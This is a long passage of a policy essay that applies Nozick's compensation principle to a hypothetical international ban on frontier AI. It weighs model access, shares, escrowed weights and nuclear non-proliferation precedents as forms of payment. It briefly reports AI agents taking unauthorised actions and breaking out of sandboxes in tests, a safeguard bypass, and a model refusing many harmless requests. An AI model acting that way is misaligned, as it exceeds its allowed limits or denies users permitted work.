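The last term can also reduce a claim to zero. Nozick says that nobody has to compensate a person who could buy protection for himself without being disadvantaged. A rich country could probably find another $0.6 billion without hardship, so it would receive nothing under his principle, although it would still lose $1.6 billion a year. The lowest measure therefore does little to deter the dominant party from stopping a rich country's project.

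### Poverty, growth and security

The amounts change considerably when the country's circumstances do. All the figures below are in billions of dollars a year.

| Circumstances | Disadvantages only | Full compensation | Negotiated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 10 |
| The country can easily spare 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 10 |
| It would have used its own staff and equipment, and has no cash to spare | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 to 10 |
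| It could never have built a model | 0 | 0 | Nothing to sell |
| Five years later, its own model would have been worth 12 and access is worth 6.5 | 0.6 or more | 6.1 | 6.1 to 10 |
| Its own model would also have provided security worth 8 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 to 10 |
| The security would have been worth 12 | 12.6 | 13.6 | No deal |

A poor country might have built its model with engineers borrowed from its universities and computers it already owned. The ban frees the engineers and computers for other work but frees no cash, so the dominant party has to provide the whole price of access. Full compensation rises to the same amount, because a smaller sum would not buy access and would be worth less to the country than its own model.

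A country that could never have afforded to build an AI model loses nothing from a ban on building one. It may need AI more than any other country, but its claim to help would have to rest on something other than the ban. If costs fell enough that the country could have afforded a model after three years, the ban would start to cause it a loss then, and a single payment based on its position today would not cover that loss.

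Growth raises a question that Nozick deliberately set aside. When someone's position is already improving, should compensation be based on "where he was heading or where he was then"? The country would receive $1.6 billion a year indefinitely if compensation were based on where it was, and $6.1 billion in the fifth year if it were based on where it was heading. The second measure is more faithful to full compensation, which compares the country's position with what would have happened otherwise. But it requires forecasting the value of a technology that nobody has built yet.

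Growth affects compensation for disadvantages only if it changes what is normal. If most countries still get no more than $6.5 billion a year from AI, the country's disadvantage remains $0.6 billion. If they get $8 billion, the country is also $1.5 billion short of the normal level, so its disadvantage rises to $2.1 billion.

Security makes the largest difference to the amount owed. Even Nozick's measure has to include a country's loss of a deterrent, as it does for his independents. It need not include what the country would have gained by bullying its neighbours, since Nozick would not let a racketeer charge for giving up threats he had no right to carry out.

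If the security is worth $12 billion, both measures exceed the $10 billion the ban is worth. The duty to pay should then prevent the ban, as Nozick intended. The dominant party could still go ahead if it found a form of compensation cheaper than money, as Nozick's agency does when it protects the independents. For example, a promise to defend the country might cost $3 billion a year to keep and be worth $12 billion to the country, if the country believed it.

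This safeguard works less well if the dominant party pays only for disadvantages. Suppose the ban is worth $1 billion to the people it protects. They pay the country $0.6 billion and come out $0.4 billion ahead, while the country, even after the payment, is $1 billion worse off than it would have been without the ban. The two sides together lose $0.6 billion. Full compensation would cost $1.6 billion, so the protected people would not impose the ban if they had to pay it. Nozick might reply that he never set out to maximise everyone's combined wealth. Still, someone who wants compensation to discourage wasteful bans has a good reason to prefer the full amount.

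### Whether anyone would volunteer

Later in the book, Nozick applies the principle to preventive detention, which means locking people up because they seem likely to commit crimes. His rule about later wrong decisions would rarely allow it. If it is ever permissible, the public must compensate the detained people for what they lose, and he suggests that only somewhere like a fenced and guarded resort, with hotels and recreation, could do that. The resort is more than luxurious enough when people who are free to live elsewhere try to get sent there. Nozick described it to show supporters of preventive detention what they would have to pay for, not to propose building one.

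One could test an AI ban in a similar way, by offering the same terms to countries that are able and free to build their own models. In the example, a country that accepted access and $0.6 billion would gain $2 billion a year from AI, while one that built its own model would gain $3 billion. No country would accept until the payment rose above $1.6 billion. The test therefore measures full compensation, and a payment too small to pass it could still satisfy Nozick's principle.

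Nozick wrote that, since only disadvantages must be compensated, it might be enough to hold detained people in a place slightly less attractive than one they would choose. But detention restricts a person's life so severely that its disadvantages are hard to estimate, and he thought it would probably require full compensation. A ban on training a few of the largest models is much milder, because it leaves most of a country's AI industry alone. The case for full compensation would be much stronger if the dominant party enforced the ban with chip controls, which also hurt harmless users.

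The test is easy to misuse. Countries that could never build a model would accept almost any offer, so their enthusiasm says little about whether the terms are fair to a country that could. A country that accepts because it expects to lose its chip supply otherwise is not a volunteer either. Even real volunteers may not be typical. If another country's own model would have been worth $9 billion a year to it, full compensation would be

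(9 − 2) − (4 − 2.6) = $5.6 billion,

and it would have good reason to reject terms that others were happy to accept.

### When those who forbid are poor

Nozick also considers a community of subsistence farmers who cannot afford to compensate a dangerous person for restraining him. They may still restrain him, but they must give up enough that they end up about as badly off as he is. He is still disadvantaged, but no more than everyone else. Nozick calls a society impoverished if it cannot pay the compensation it owes without becoming disadvantaged itself.

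Suppose that a single neighbour imposes the ban in the example and has no money to spare. If it pays $0.3 billion, both countries end up $0.3 billion short. Nozick leaves open whether "equivalent" means that everyone should lose the same amount, lose the same percentage or end up in the same position. If the neighbour's economy were twice as large as the restrained country's, equal percentages would mean the neighbour bore $0.4 billion of the shortfall and the restrained country $0.2 billion.

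A leading AI power could not use this rule to avoid paying $0.6 billion. It might have a better case if it stopped dozens of countries from building AI and owed them all compensation for lost security. But if it withheld payment, it would have to accept losses of its own until it was no better off than the countries it had stopped, and the most obvious way to do that would be to stop building frontier models too. If nobody can afford the compensation for a ban, Nozick's rule leads to much the same result as a treaty that binds everyone.

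Rabinowitz finds the rule unfair to the rich. He imagines very poor people who move in beside a dangerous factory and order its owner to make it safe or close it. The owner cannot afford safer methods, so he closes it and is much worse off. Under the rule, the newcomers owe him nothing because he is still richer than they are, even though the factory was there first. In the AI case, a group of very poor countries could forbid an American company's project without paying, if the project was dangerous enough to forbid. But they could not enforce the ban, so in practice the rule would do little to protect them.

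### Objections to the principle

Nozick never worked out what counts as the normal situation, so Rabinowitz asks whether it is the average in a person's own society, and whether it would get worse if many poor people moved there. The example has the same problem. If countries normally manage with an older model that costs $1 billion a year, the country could buy that model with the money it saved and would have no claim under the principle. If the comparison is only with rich countries that all use the latest models, the country may need $0.6 billion or more. The dominant party would prefer the first comparison.

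Rabinowitz also asks what people owe to someone who was already below the normal level and was taking the risk to reach it. Nozick does not answer this question. A poor country that hoped to escape poverty by building its own AI would be in this position.

Another of Rabinowitz's examples concerns two factories that use the same dangerous process. One has a rich owner, and under Nozick's principle the neighbours may close it without compensating him, because he has other ways to make money. The other belongs to poor people who opened it with charitable donations, and to close it the neighbours would have to pay them enough to lift them out of disadvantage. Rabinowitz expects the neighbours to put up with the danger until these owners have prospered, and then to forbid the process. He objects that the amount of risk people may impose on others should not depend on how rich they are.

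Nozick could answer that the neighbours may close either factory, and that wealth affects only who pays for the extra safety. It is reasonable for a rich owner to pay for it himself. But this answer does little to help neighbours who cannot afford to pay. The objection matters less for the gravest AI risks, because people may stop a project as reckless as Russian roulette without compensating its developer, however poor the developer is.

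Rabinowitz also considers people who have another motive for a ban, such as attracting new industry to the area. He thinks Nozick would have to grant extra compensation to the people they restrain, but Nozick never says how much. Nozick allows the lower payment only when the people imposing a ban gain nothing from it except a smaller risk that someone will violate their rights. The dominant party in the example would gain more than that if it also won $3 billion of new business. The country's loss would not change, so neither of the two lower measures would give the country a share of the profit. In a negotiation, the highest price the country could hope for would rise from $10 billion to $13 billion.

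It is also unclear how Nozick's agency would raise the money. If a billion people benefited from the ban, a payment of $0.6 billion would cost each of them only 60 cents a year. Each might gladly pay that to be safer, but would be just as safe without paying if the others paid. Nozick does not let the agency tax them. Rabinowitz would let people enforce a limited version of the principle of fairness that applies only to schemes that protect people from harm. If you call an ambulance for an unconscious stranger, or board up a neighbour's broken windows while he is away, it seems reasonable to ask for your costs back. Rabinowitz accepts that his version conflicts with Nozick's rule against using force on people who have done nothing wrong.

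The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another way to raise the money, based on Nozick's premises. If people may sometimes cross a boundary as long as they compensate the victim, an agency could tax its beneficiaries and compensate them with the protection that the tax pays for. This is a good answer, but it undermines Nozick's objections to ordinary taxation. Governments tax people anyway, so the problem of raising the money would arise mainly between governments, because each would have a reason to wait for another to pay for a ban that made every country safer.

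Any payment also depends on someone's estimate of the loss. Warren notes that many anarchists, especially those influenced by the Austrian school of economics, doubt that anyone can measure how much worse off an interference makes a person. In the example, full compensation depends on the country's claim that its own model would have been worth $5 billion. If it claimed $8 billion, the payment would rise from $1.6 billion to $4.6 billion, and outsiders would find it hard to prove the country wrong. The payment for disadvantages depends mainly on the price of access and the country's planned budget, which are easier to check, although the country could still cheat by understating what it had meant to spend. Being easier to check is probably the best practical argument for Nozick's lower measure.

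The lower measure is easier to check partly because it ignores what the loss means to the person who suffers it. Handfield gives the example of an independent who loves the thrill of hunting down people who have wronged him. The agency's protection does not replace that thrill, yet Nozick would not count him as disadvantaged. Similarly, if a country took great pride in building its own AI, the lower measure would not count the loss of that pride.

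Handfield suggests that such a standard may be fair when other things can easily replace what a person has lost. A court may make a debtor hand over $100,000 in banknotes, but it may not make him work off the debt as a slave, partly because hardly anything can replace his freedom. By this test, money could compensate a country much better for the income its model would have earned than for lost security. The independent could object that the thrill is irreplaceable to him, and Handfield admits that he has no entirely satisfactory answer. He adds only that nobody would let a debtor keep his banknotes because he was sentimentally attached to them.

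## Whether model access could pay what is owed

Money compensates more easily for the income a forbidden AI project would have earned than for the security it would have provided. Access to someone else's model has a similar limit, since it replaces only some of the different things a developer may lose by having to stop.

### What a developer loses

Model access is best at replacing the use of the technology. If a tax office wants a model to sort forms, it hardly matters who trained the model as long as it works. However, the owner decides what the model will refuse to do. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic's public model Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic said that its safeguards were as strong as the previous model's. If so, the previous model had probably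 been refusing a lot of harmless requests, and its users could only wait for Anthropic to fix it.

A company that loses its own model can still earn income by selling products built on another developer's model. But it has to pay the model's owner for every use, and the owner may raise its prices or launch a competing product.

Access does little to preserve *skills*. Engineers who use a model over the internet learn to build things with it, but not to train one or to examine its inner workings for signs of danger. A country that trained no models for ten years would probably lose most of the people who knew how. If it then lost access, it could not resume where it had left off.

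Whether access replaces *security* depends on whom the country fears. A model that finds software flaws is useful against criminal hackers, but much less useful against the government that controls it, because that government could switch it off at the start of a conflict.

A state that can build its own AI also has bargaining power, because it can turn down a bad offer. It loses this power when it closes its laboratories, and may lose more as its hospitals and ministries come to rely on the foreign model. A few countries would keep some leverage through the chip supply chain, but most have nothing comparable. Shamir (2026) points out in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Belfield notes that many of its steps depend on only one to three companies.

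Finally, a developer has a say in how AI is built, including which languages its model handles well and whose values it reflects. Lawfare describes the demand for national AI as partly a response to the need to protect a country's culture. Customers can complain or leave, but they don't make these decisions. Nozick would probably not count losing this say as a disadvantage today, because hardly anyone has it. He might if most countries had it and the ban took it from a few.

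### Protection against the dominant party's customers

Nozick's agency compensates independents by protecting them against its own clients, not by giving them general help. The closest equivalent in AI is defence against harm that people do with the dominant party's models, which a cheap subscription to those models would not provide. The dominant party would have to watch for customers who used its models to attack the country forbidden to develop its own AI, cut them off, help to prosecute them and make sure that their victims received compensation.

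Project Glasswing is the closest practical example. In April 2026 Anthropic decided its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic reported that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Some of this protection reaches people who have no access. When a partner repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the repair is safer, even in countries that Anthropic does not serve. A dominant party could also scan an independent state's software on request and hand over the repairs. Nobody could withdraw a repair, which makes it more dependable than access. But new software brings new flaws, so the service would have to continue. The state would also have to show its software to a foreign power that might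 not disclose the worst flaws it found.

A rival has good reason to worry about that, because Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Those adversaries need protection from the dominant party itself, which Glasswing does not offer.

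### Who received Claude Mythos

The Decoder reported that Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and gave access to another 40 organisations that it did not name. European regulators were barely involved. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, though it had not yet been able to test the model.

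Britain's AI Security Institute did better. It published its own evaluation in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

By June, Anthropic had announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Each partner had to meet its security requirements first. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All 14 are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America.

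Access narrowed again with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected American organisations could use it at first. The British institute did not receive it before release. According to the Financial Times, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute in this way, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5.

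Anthropic did not explain its decision. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent" and said that the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic and noted that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A single withheld model does not prove a change of policy, but it shows that a foreign tester has little say when its access depends on the developer's goodwill.

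The European Union waited longer for access. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5. Anthropic had released that model's successor by then.

It makes sense for a security programme to choose its partners, since every additional user makes theft or misuse more likely. And Anthropic owed these countries no compensation, because it had not forbidden them to build anything. But a dominant party that handed out compensation in the same way would favour its friends and the owners of important software over those disadvantaged by the ban, who are owed compensation under Nozick's principle.

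### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, according to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, so it switched both models off for all customers the same day.

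Americans therefore lost access too. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the NSA were among those affected. Older Claude models stayed available, and some early partners kept Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Some of the officials involved later thought the document that had raised the alarm was misleading, according to press reports cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

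Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

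Foreign governments objected both to losing the models and to having had no warning:

- *European Union.* The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, insisted that Europe was not a "security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).
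- *Britain.* Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes a member of parliament who complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The government denied reports that it had asked for an exemption, according to *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.
- *India.* The debate there produced proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion, and calls to use open and Chinese models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes.
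- *United Arab Emirates.* A senior official told Axios that trusted partners should help to design such controls instead of having them imposed.

At a meeting during the shutdown, G7 leaders discussed exempting a limited number of partners from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Chatham House warned that such a scheme would make other countries more afraid of falling behind.

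Shamir thought the immediate harm to Europe was small, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained available and most work does not need the best model. IAPP rejected the popular description of the order as a "kill switch" against Europe. The order may have had little to do with Europe. Fortune (2026) called foreign customers collateral damage in a dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic.

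That explanation is not reassuring to anyone who relies on access as compensation. Foreign users had broken no agreement and could not have prevented the cut-off. If their governments had closed their own laboratories in return for access, they would have lost the compensation while still being bound by the ban. Anthropic also wanted to keep serving them and could not, so a company's promise of access offers little assurance unless its government makes the same promise.

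The risk of a cut-off lowers the value of access even in years when nothing happens. Suppose, with invented figures and leaving prices aside, that a frontier model is worth $4 billion a year to a country and the best freely available model is worth $3 billion. Suppose also that a sudden cut-off would cost the country $4 billion in disruption. If *q* is the chance of losing access for a given year, then access is worth on average

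4(1 − *q*) + *q*(3 − 4) = 4 − 5*q*

billion dollars. At a 10% chance that is $3.5 billion. At 20% it is $3 billion, no more than the free model, which nobody can switch off. A two-week interruption would do much less damage than this, but nobody knew on 12 June that it would be so short.

### Conditions that developers set themselves

American developers also limit access without orders from their government. Anthropic already did not offer its main models in China or Russia, and in September 2025 it also barred companies operating anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from such places. Under that rule, a Chinese company that closed its laboratory could not receive access to Anthropic's models as compensation, even through a subsidiary in Singapore.

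Developers also restrict what their customers may build. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use a model's output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is a cheap way to catch up, so the dominant party would have a safety reason for the rule if the copy might be as dangerous as the original. But the rule also covers harmless competitors. A firm that used a frontier model's answers to train a small rival chatbot could lose its access even though it would endanger nobody.

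If access were compensation, this condition would be hard to defend. A developer that accepted access would face a wider ban than one that refused it, because it would have to give up safe projects as well as dangerous ones. The dominant party could fairly apply the condition only to models it was already entitled to forbid.

### What the free alternative is worth

Access is worth more if the alternatives, mainly open-weight models, are poor. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk as much as they suggest, but in June 2026 Shamir described open models as "only months behind".

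A delay of a few months hardly matters for most office work, but it can matter a great deal in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* similarly suggests that countries using open models may still want assured access to frontier models for a few specialised purposes.

A ban would change this comparison, because the best open models come from independent developers, mainly in China, and those developers would have to stop. People could keep the copies they had, but the copies would get older. If the gap was six months when the ban began and the dominant party kept up its pace, then after two years it would be

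6 + 24 = 30 months.

Access would become more valuable each year simply because the ban had stopped the alternative from improving. A dominant party could not reasonably cite today's open models as proof that the countries it restrained had a good substitute, or count the rising value of access as growing generosity.

Ito (2026) argues that competitive advantage will come from evaluating and combining many models, not from owning one. This is a good argument against expensive national projects while many suppliers compete, but a weaker one if a ban leaves only the dominant party's models at the frontier. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* describes a harsher argument by the American official Jacob Helberg, who expects countries that insist on owning their chips, data and models to produce small copies of last year's breakthroughs. If he is right, those countries would lose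 less by stopping. Even so, a hospital might prefer last year's model to a better one that it could suddenly lose access to.

### Other ways to pay

Other forms of payment would replace different losses, and some would be harder to take back.

| Payment | What it could replace | How easily the dominant party could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Use and some income | At once |
| Computing capacity on home soil | Use, if the country has a model to run; some skills and bargaining power | Slowly if the country owns the chips; at once if a foreign company runs them |
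| Weights held in trust | Use after a cut-off | With difficulty, though the copy goes out of date |
| Shares in the developer | Income and perhaps a small say | By freezing or confiscating them |
| Cash | Income | Not once paid, though later instalments may stop |
| Votes over the system | A say, bargaining power and perhaps security | Easily, unless the system cannot run without the voters |

Shamir recommends that Europe build computing capacity partly to gain leverage over American developers, who are short of it. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity. One reader replied that the June order had applied even to foreigners working inside American laboratories. Control therefore depends on which government the company must obey, wherever its computers are.

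Tech Policy Press notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google now sell "sovereign" cloud services with encryption and local data storage. These may help a country achieve what *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) calls interdependence sovereignty, the ability to regulate what crosses its borders. But the companies are American and would have to obey an American order to stop service. A country that owned its chips and had a model to run on them would be much safer from such an order. The dominant party would then want to inspect the chips, since enough of them could also train a forbidden model.

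The country could get a model through *weights held in trust*. A neutral trustee would keep a copy of the dominant party's model and run it for the country if the dominant party cut off access without good cause. Software buyers use a similar arrangement, called escrow, in case their supplier goes bankrupt. Because the trustee would run the model itself, it could keep the safeguards in place without handing over the weights. It would need its own computers, excellent security and a copy of every new version. Someone would also have to decide what counted as good cause, which could be difficult, since in June Anthropic and its own government could not agree on whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

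Shares would replace lost income and keep pace with the industry's growth better than a fixed sum. In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "open global investment", under which companies would develop artificial general intelligence and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. A dominant party could give shares to the developers it stopped, though Bostrom did not propose the scheme as compensation for a ban.

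Critics object that the proposal would legitimise enormous fortunes for founders and early investors who they believe put everyone else in danger. Defenders reply that governments could raise taxes on the largest gains, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on gains above $1 trillion. Giving shares to developers forbidden to build AI would partly meet the objection, because some of the wealth would go to people who had stopped building it.

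A more awkward problem is that owning a large part of the dominant developer would give the forbidden countries less reason to insist that it be careful, since shareholders lose money when rules slow the company down. Shares also do not always carry a vote. One critic who turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic recalled that the manager of an investment vehicle would have held the votes. And a government can freeze foreign holdings, as Western governments did with roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

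*Cash* is simpler, and a payment in advance is almost impossible to take back. It suits a start-up that has lost its main product and could move into another business, but is much less suitable for a state that needs frontier AI and can't find anyone to sell it.

An irrevocable payment also creates a problem for enforcement, since a country could accept it and build the forbidden system anyway. O'Keefe therefore prefers benefits that the provider can cut off. Nozick's principle requires the dominant party to compensate a country that obeys the ban, but not one that ignores it. An agreement could therefore allow the dominant party to withdraw access only after a proven breach, with several months' notice and an appeal to a body that it does not control. Urgent dangers would need an exception, but the agreement could at least require the dominant party to pay for the interruption if the alarm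 turned out to be false.

*Votes over the system* would do the most for a country that fears the dominant party itself. A treaty could, for example, forbid the use of the model in military operations unless most members agreed. A promise of this kind is easy to break when one country controls the building, so the members might divide a cryptographic key among themselves. If there were ten parts and the system needed seven to start, any

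10 − 7 + 1 = 4

members could keep it switched off by withholding theirs. A dominant party with three parts could not start it alone.

This would fail if the dominant party had kept a second copy, and members would find it very hard to prove that it had not. They would need inspectors in its laboratories and some way to account for its chips, much as they would under a treaty that stopped everyone. The dominant party would also give up much of the military advantage its lead had brought. It might agree if it mainly wanted to prevent an accident, but a government that wanted to stay ahead of its rivals would probably offer them subscriptions instead.

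## How earlier exchanges of restraint for access were kept

Governments have exchanged restraint for technology, money or security before, and some AI proposals borrow from those agreements. Belfield modelled his chip agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ho and colleagues cite a bank of nuclear fuel as a precedent for sharing AI. The states that gave something up agreed to do so, at least formally, so they received inducements rather than compensation in Nozick's sense. In either case, though, a state has to worry about whether the other side will keep providing the promised benefits after getting what it wanted.

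### Nuclear technology in return for not building a bomb

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise never to make or acquire any, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that forgo nuclear weapons receive two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Neither article sets an amount or a deadline, so a breach of either is hard to prove.

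Suppliers delivered a good deal of technology. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, counted more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000, some of which predate the treaty. The record on disarmament is worse. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia cut their arsenals as the Cold War ended. But the last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026, and the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, sees no replacement for such agreements.

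The restraint promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly held. About 190 states have joined, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. We can't easily tell how much the promised technology contributed to this restraint, since many members never wanted a bomb and others relied on an ally's.

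### How the suppliers narrowed the offer

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1978 the United States would export nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992.

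Exporters also became reluctant to sell equipment for enriching uranium, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked exporters to stop selling such equipment to any country that did not already have it. They could not agree, so the United States sought similar promises from individual buyers. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel at home. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) describes a revival of such proposals, many of which offered an assured supply of fuel in return.

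A country that signed in 1968 could complain that the suppliers had reduced its compensation after it had renounced nuclear weapons. The suppliers could reply that a right to develop nuclear energy does not oblige anyone to sell a particular machine. The treaty's wording allows both readings because it does not say who decides what exchange is "possible". A promise of "the fullest possible access" to AI models would have the same weakness.

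India objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it permanently allowed some countries a weapon that it denied to others. After India tested more weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, accused the nuclear powers of "nuclear apartheid". In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its own rule, so India could buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its bombs. Countries that had given up the bomb for the same technology had reason to feel cheated. If a dominant party later gave a holdout access to its AI models on easier terms, countries that had already stopped their own AI development would regret it.

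### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Access can also undermine the restraint it is meant to secure. Fuhrmann found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the likelihood. Fuhrmann supports the statistics with case studies of India and Pakistan.

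In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the IAEA's aid projects from 1972 onward. They found that aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and handling it after use, was a significant factor in states' decisions to seek nuclear weapons.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a more reassuring conclusion by looking at nuclear power stations instead of aid. Between 1954 and 2000, countries with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, compared with 0.25% for countries without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with reactors had the higher rate, at 0.51% compared with 0.20%. But after he controlled for differences in wealth and industry, this gap shrank and was no longer close to statistical significance. Weapons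 programmes are so rare that such tests could miss a real effect.

Miller accepts that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. He thinks the programme's political effects offset this, because it attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and because a country that depends on imported fuel and parts has more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may even hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons, partly by helping its scientists find work abroad.

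These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. More than 20 of the countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Countries that already wanted a bomb may also have sought more help. Together, the studies suggest that helping a country make its own fuel is riskier than helping it generate electricity. The closest distinction in AI is between teaching a country to train frontier models and letting it use one.

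### The fuel bank

A country that gives up uranium enrichment has to trust its suppliers to keep delivering fuel. The IAEA set up a fuel bank to reduce the risk that they won't. Since 2019 it has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, roughly enough to fuel one large power reactor for three years. Donors contributed about $150 million, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett.

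A member can buy from the bank if its normal supply fails for political reasons and the IAEA has no outstanding concerns about its compliance. The member pays the market price and does not have to renounce enrichment, so the bank insures members against losing their supply rather than rewarding them for restraint. No country is known to have used it, which might mean it deters suppliers from cutting anyone off, or only that the commercial market works well. The bank would be too small to help if several large customers lost their supplies at once.

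### Offers of fuel to Iran

Iran has been the most severe test of exchanging enrichment for fuel. In a 2015 agreement, it limited uranium enrichment to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a weapon, in return for relief from economic sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg enriched to that level.

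That spring American negotiators had proposed a regional consortium to enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours. Iran wanted the enrichment done on its own soil. The two sides were still negotiating when Israel attacked Iran in June, and the United States then joined the attack.

Talks resumed in February 2026. The United States demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent terms (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*, 2026). Iran offered to pause enrichment for some years or reduce it to 1.5%. But a few days earlier, Iran's foreign minister had said that the United States was not asking for zero enrichment (Reuters, *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says*, 2026).

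The American envoy Steve Witkoff also offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors. Iran refused, calling the offer "an assault on our dignity", and Witkoff concluded that Iran really wanted to enrich uranium. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. An American official said afterwards that Iran had met generous offers with "games and tricks" so that it could eventually make a bomb, according to L'Orient Today's *US accuses Iran of 'games and tricks' in nuclear talks* (2026).

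The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* (2026) disputes Witkoff's inference. Iran regards enrichment as a sovereign right under Article IV, and it had little reason to rely on the United States for fuel after the United States had left one agreement and bombed Iran during negotiations over another. Delivery was also uncertain because Congress could block the cooperation agreement that American fuel would have required. The association, an American group that supports arms control, agrees that Iran's own proposal did not restrict enrichment enough to be an effective barrier to a bomb.

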